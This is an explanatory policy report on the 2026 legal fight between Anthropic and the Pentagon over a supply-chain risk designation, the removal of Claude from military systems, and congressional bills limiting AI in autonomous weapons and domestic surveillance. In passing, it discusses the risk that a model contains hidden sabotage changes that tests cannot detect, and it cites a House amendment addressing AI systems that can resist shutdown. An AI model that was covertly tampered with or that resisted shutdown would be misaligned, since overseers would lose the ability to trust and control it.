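Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged that designation in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit and asked the court to suspend it while the case continued.

On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges declined to make the military keep dealing with an "unwanted vendor". They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing the military's AI supply during a war. Their *Order* (2026) did not settle whether the designation was lawful.

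Lin's order weakens that reasoning, since two weeks earlier she had blocked the other measures without requiring the Pentagon to use Claude. But the judges had some reason for concern. Other companies also supplied the military with products that contained Claude, and the Pentagon could not remove it from those just by ending its own agreement. It could have negotiated new terms with each contractor, but that would have been slow in wartime.

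The same judges heard the full case on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of them, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth. The court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. He thought balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

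Section 3252 requires a risk from "an adversary", but the 2018 act helps the Pentagon by covering "any person" who might sabotage or manipulate a system. Lin's argument that a stubborn vendor is not an adversary therefore does not directly apply to the 2018 act. But the courts also disagreed about the evidence. Lin found no articulable basis to suspect sabotage, while the majority in Washington found "ample support" for Hegseth's conclusion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

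The majority's position is easier to defend given that tests cannot rule out hidden changes in a new model. A developer with declared moral objections to some military uses has a motive to make such changes, and the military should not have to wait for sabotage before it acts. But every AI developer could make the same changes, and most have some moral views. If distrust is enough to justify a designation, the secretary can designate almost any vendor that argues with him.

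The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces a passage from the April order in which the appeals judges described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's determination. Lin, however, thought Anthropic's public criticism had caused the punishment. If the appeals judges are right, a vendor could face the same designation for a refusal it never mentioned in public.

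On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. Its petition says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made a similar complaint and warned of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

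The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, but they are notable because courts rarely grant such petitions.

Lin's ruling may not last either. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government was expected to fight it. An appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco, where the government's appeal of the March injunction had been on hold until the court in Washington ruled. For now, the designation under the 2018 act stands. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*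 (2026) explains that it restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

### Whether the government could compel a vendor

Neither court decided whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did, so no judge had to interpret it. Lin mentioned the threat only as evidence that Hegseth did not really see Anthropic as a danger.

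A vendor is therefore free to refuse only as long as the government does not invoke a statute that overrides that freedom. If it did, a court would have to decide whether the statute covers access to a language model, and whether an order to supply the model could remove the conditions in the vendor's licence, as Hegseth wanted.

An order to train away a model's refusals would also raise a free-speech question. Anthropic could argue that its choices about what Claude refuses express its values, and that such an order would compel speech. The government could reply that a model that sorts phone records for an intelligence unit is a tool, and that governments often make companies change how their tools work. Lin considered neither argument, because her ruling concerned what Anthropic's leaders had said in public and in negotiations, not what Claude produces.

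In a similar dispute in 2016, the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected, partly on free-speech grounds, but the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before the court ruled on the objection.

The Pentagon would also have a practical reason to hesitate before forcing Anthropic to build a model against its will, because doing so would make the fear of tampering more reasonable.

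### Removing Claude from Pentagon systems

The Pentagon began to drop Anthropic long before either court reached a final decision. On 5 March its chief information officer told all its components to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. They also had to add the ban to current and future contracts with defense companies. Three weeks later Lin blocked the orders on which this instruction was based, but the Pentagon kept moving to other vendors.

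Changing models takes time because the military has to test each one. Before the military approved a Claude model, outside cloud providers and the Pentagon checked the model's security, gave it prompts that imitated real work, and compared its answers with those of baseline models and people. A replacement presumably needs similar checks, and staff then have to adapt the systems they built around Claude.

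Some of the cost fell on other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and would have to re-engineer products for the government. They blamed how suddenly the ban came and the lack of clear guidance, so a planned change of supplier might have cost much less.

Around early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude, but sources who spoke to the BBC contradicted this. Even by the Pentagon's account, the phase-out took about seven months, more than a month longer than Trump had allowed.

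The delay is good evidence that the Pentagon depended too heavily on one supplier. The Pentagon was also fighting a war with Iran for part of that time, and it could keep using Claude because Anthropic kept supplying it. If a vendor had gone bankrupt or stopped supplying its model, the military might have been without a tested replacement for months. A lawful-use clause would not have helped, because it governs what the military may do with a model, not whether the vendor keeps supplying it. A second model, already tested and installed, would protect the military against both a vendor's conditions and the loss of that vendor.

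Leaving Anthropic also meant giving up its newer models, and parts of the government apparently did not want to do that. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos while the rest of the department was removing Claude. The government gave her no evidence explaining why it would work this way with a company it considered an unacceptable security risk.

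## Congress and the proposal to set the limits by statute

The courts have ruled on how the Pentagon may treat a vendor that refuses its terms, but not on what the military should be free to do with AI. Congress can decide that by law instead of leaving it to a company or the Pentagon. It usually sets defense policy through the National Defense Authorization Act, which it passes every year. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version for fiscal 2027 that would restrict autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the subjects of Anthropic's two exceptions.

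### The argument against governing by contract

Tillipman calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract" and considers it "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". A contract binds only its signatories, so Anthropic's exceptions could limit the military's use of Claude but not its use of other companies' models. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that a government version of xAI's Grok contributed to work in the Maven Smart System. American forces used that system to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. Claude ran in Maven too, but Anthropic's terms did not apply to Grok.

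The parties can also change a contract in private. The public learned of OpenAI's new surveillance terms because Altman posted an internal memo about them. Tillipman notes that the terms came from a public backlash rather than a formal legal review. They tightened the limits, but the parties could loosen them just as quickly without telling anyone. If the Pentagon breaks a term, the vendor can usually object only afterwards.

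A statute applies no matter which model the military uses, Congress debates it in public, and changing it takes another vote. Tillipman concludes that these questions belong to Congress and the courts. Her argument shows that contracts are a poor substitute for law, but not that they are worse than nothing. OpenAI obtained a sentence about purchased data in its contract within days. The House approved a warrant requirement for such data in 2024, but the Senate has never passed it.

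### The Senate committee's text

The committee would forbid the military to let AI or autonomous systems use lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" or launch a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid using them to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connected these bans with the Anthropic dispute.

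The ban on lethal force uses the standard in Directive 3000.09, under which a commander can exercise "appropriate" judgment without approving each attack. A critic of an earlier Senate bill with similar wording told Responsible Statecraft that the undefined word "appropriate" was a "loophole".

The Senate committee's text would require autonomous weapons to keep records of how they select targets, and operators to be able to supervise the weapons, stop them and take manual control if they fail, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon would also have to sort autonomous weapons and targeting software into two tiers of risk, each with its own required level of human judgment, and train operators to question and override the software's proposals. But the text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies,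 so the committee was not trying to keep the military from building lethal autonomous weapons.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, added a requirement to the defense bill that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. His amendment would write Directive 3000.09 into law, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Trump had just ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. If Congress enacted the amendment, Hegseth could still rewrite the directive, but he could not make its limits weaker than the statute's. The Barrier Removal Board could not remove the requirement either, because it cannot waive statutes.

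Kelly defined his phrase in the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill from which the committee took substantial portions. Under his definition, a commander or operator must be able to understand the weapon's operational context, "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force", and ensure that the attack complies with the law. Kelly qualified the ability to intervene with "when appropriate given system design", and required the design features only "to the maximum extent practicable".

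Kelly's bill sets out how the military could field a weapon that chooses and attacks targets without human supervision. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would first have to certify the weapon, after independent testers had tried to jam and deceive it. The bill therefore allows weapons that Anthropic's exception would exclude. Under Kelly's amendment, a human must be able to take responsibility for an attack but need not approve it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore overstated its effect when they wrote that it would block the elimination of human involvement in the kill chain.

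The surveillance ban could change more, because it might outlaw something the Pentagon now believes is legal. Under the ban as Bloomberg Law describes it, an agency could not use a model to profile a million residents, however it had obtained their records. Read literally, the ban would also stop Claude from analysing one suspected spy's calls under a court-approved wiretap, which Anthropic's exception permits.

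The committee probably did not intend that. Just Security describes the ban as covering "certain domestic surveillance activities", and the Arms Control Association found the text less specific on surveillance than the rival Democratic bills. The ban's value will depend on its exceptions. If the final version exempts surveillance that other laws allow, the Pentagon could argue that it is already allowed to buy and analyse commercial data, and that the ban changes nothing.

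### The House bill and the separate proposals

The House passed its own defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the watchdog group POGO. Just Security found it less prescriptive than the Senate committee's. Its main provision on military AI, from the California Democrat Sara Jacobs, would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that influences decisions about force. That includes software for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported. (Weaponeering means choosing a weapon to suit a target.)

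This would cover systems like Maven. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed targets, the number of wrongful attacks depended mostly on how carefully officers reviewed the list. The Senate's ban on autonomous force would not address careless review, though its training and testing rules might help. The House provision addresses it directly but leaves the Pentagon to write the rules, so it would not by itself make any use unlawful.

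Jacobs also joined Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, in a separate bill that would narrow what is lawful. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because these are alternatives, oversight alone would satisfy the requirement. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI. Missile defense would be exempt.

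The verification rule is a sensible response to automation bias, but an old database also counts as a non-AI source. In the example, a perfect check against old records would catch all 30 of the model's own mistakes but none of the 20 that came from the records. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. A duty to verify might have made no difference there unless it also required recent information.

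Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed the same three bans as the committee, but her version included a waiver that the committee dropped. It would have allowed the defense secretary to waive the ban on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances", provided the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of a human operator doing similar work.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed more detailed limits in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. The bill would hold a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI had contributed. A drone that lost contact with its operator could attack only targets an operator had already selected, which would remove one of the main military reasons for putting a model on board. Schiff also tied the rules to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI "as in effect on January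 1, 2025", so a later defense secretary could not weaken the law by rewriting the principles. OpenAI's published terms provide only part of this protection.

A proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would ban AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons but otherwise focuses on oversight. It would require the Pentagon to document and audit "high-consequence" uses, which include intelligence support for lethal targeting and "homeland-facing surveillance or monitoring" (U.S. Senate, 2026).

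### Effects on vendors

These provisions regulate the Pentagon, and none would protect a vendor that refuses a lawful use or bar vendors from setting their own restrictions. They would still affect vendors by narrowing what a contract for "all lawful purposes" permits. If Congress banned the profiling of people in the United States, every existing lawful-use contract would stop covering it without renegotiation. The ban would apply equally to open-weight models, whose developers have no filter to block such profiling.

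A statute would not help a vendor that objects to a use that remains lawful. Anthropic's exception excludes some weapons that the Senate text allows, and the Pentagon could drop the company for insisting on it. Under the appeals court's September ruling, the Pentagon might also designate such a vendor a supply-chain risk. Congress could prevent that by specifying that openly insisting on a contract term is not grounds for a designation. It could instead write Hegseth's lawful-use clause into law, which would give his demand the democratic authority he claimed for it in February.

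### Speed, secrecy and flexibility

The committee approved its text in June, and Congress had still not passed it in early December. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their release, so a law about particular models would be out of date before it took effect. Most of these bills avoid that problem by requiring that people be able to, for example, stop an attack or reconstruct it afterwards. Those requirements make sense for any model.

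Secrecy weakens both statutes and contracts, since officials can break either without the public finding out. But Congress, unlike a vendor, can demand classified briefings and compel testimony. Kelly's bill would give the defense committees a classified briefing on weapon failures at least twice a year and let operators report problems "without fear of reprisal".

Someone inside the Pentagon also has to look for the failures, and the Senate text gives much of that work to the office of the director of operational test and evaluation. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. An observer who considered the exceptions in Slotkin's bill strict still told Responsible Statecraft that the Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined enough.

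Loss of flexibility is a more serious objection. If an enemy fielded drones that reacted faster than people could, American commanders might need weapons that Congress had banned, and Congress might take months to lift the ban. Slotkin's waiver was meant for such cases. The committee's ban looks stricter without it, but the Pentagon can interpret the word "appropriate" broadly. A clear ban with a waiver would probably be better than a vague ban without one, because the secretary would have to invoke the waiver for a particular weapon and give reasons, whereas the Pentagon's lawyers can read "appropriate" generously without disclosing that they have done so.

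### Reliability under a statute

Congress can decide whether a use is lawful, but that does not settle whether a model is good enough for it. Kelly's proposal would require the testing director to certify that a weapon meets "the reliability standards of the Department", so the Pentagon would still set the standard. An amendment that Representative Valerie Foushee filed with the House Rules Committee would similarly let the defense secretary determine which advanced AI systems pose "an unacceptable risk to human control", including any that have shown they can resist shutdown.

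Slotkin's comparison with human operators is more precise, and it gives the kind of test that Amodei's argument from unreliability lacked. The result would depend heavily on the conditions of the trial. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security. That version would have failed Slotkin's test, and a better one might pass in clear weather but still be dangerous in snow.

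An error rate also doesn't account for the number of attacks. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 100 attempts and a human operator does so three times in 100. The weapon passes because its error rate is lower, but if it attacks 1,000 targets in the time the operator needs to attack 100, it makes ten mistakes to the operator's three. Just Security notes that the bills do not address the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations.

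Vendors' knowledge of their models would still matter after Congress set limits by statute. If a law permitted a use that Anthropic thought Claude was unfit for, the company could warn the Pentagon or decline to sell, much as it did in February. The defense act for fiscal 2026 already requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). That framework could at least give officials a common method for checking such a warning.

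### The defense bill in December 2026

The committee sent its bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it despite his own amendment, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency, including about the war with Iran. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that the Senate voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes it needed to proceed. POGO expected that the Senate might have to negotiate with the House using only the committee's text.

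On 3 December Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the procedure for a year-end package that could combine the defense bill with temporary government funding. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Thune thought the defense bill could pass as part of such a package, but that Trump and House Republicans might not accept proposed limits on funding for operations against Iran. By 7 December senators were close to releasing a text. According to Political Wire's *Thune Eyes 'Megadeal' as Shutdown Looms* (2026), House Republican leaders preferred to pass temporary funding first and perhaps take up the defense bill a week later.

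No compromise text is public, so it is not yet known which AI provisions will survive. Just Security wrote in July that at least some safeguards were highly likely to become law. Incident reporting seems to be among the more likely to survive, because both bills include it. The surveillance ban has no obvious counterpart in the House bill, so negotiators could more easily drop it.

Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, with Hakeem Jeffries the presumptive speaker of the House. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. But Democrats wrote most of these proposals, and will be able to schedule votes on them and include them in the first draft of the next defense bill. They could also subpoena the AI contracts that Senator Warren requested in July, and take up matters these bills leave out, such as warrants for purchased data or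 protection for vendors that refuse.

Any statutory limits will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Vetoes of the defense bill are uncommon, though Trump vetoed one in December 2020 and Congress overrode him. Another override would need many Republican votes. Some Republicans support limits of this kind. The Senate committee's Republican majority accepted the AI provisions, and Senator Tom Cotton joined Kelly in a bill to study how AI affects the people who operate it. But "appropriate levels of human judgment" is much easier to accept than a strict ban. A law that could survive a veto would probably look more like the committee's text than Anthropic's two exceptions.
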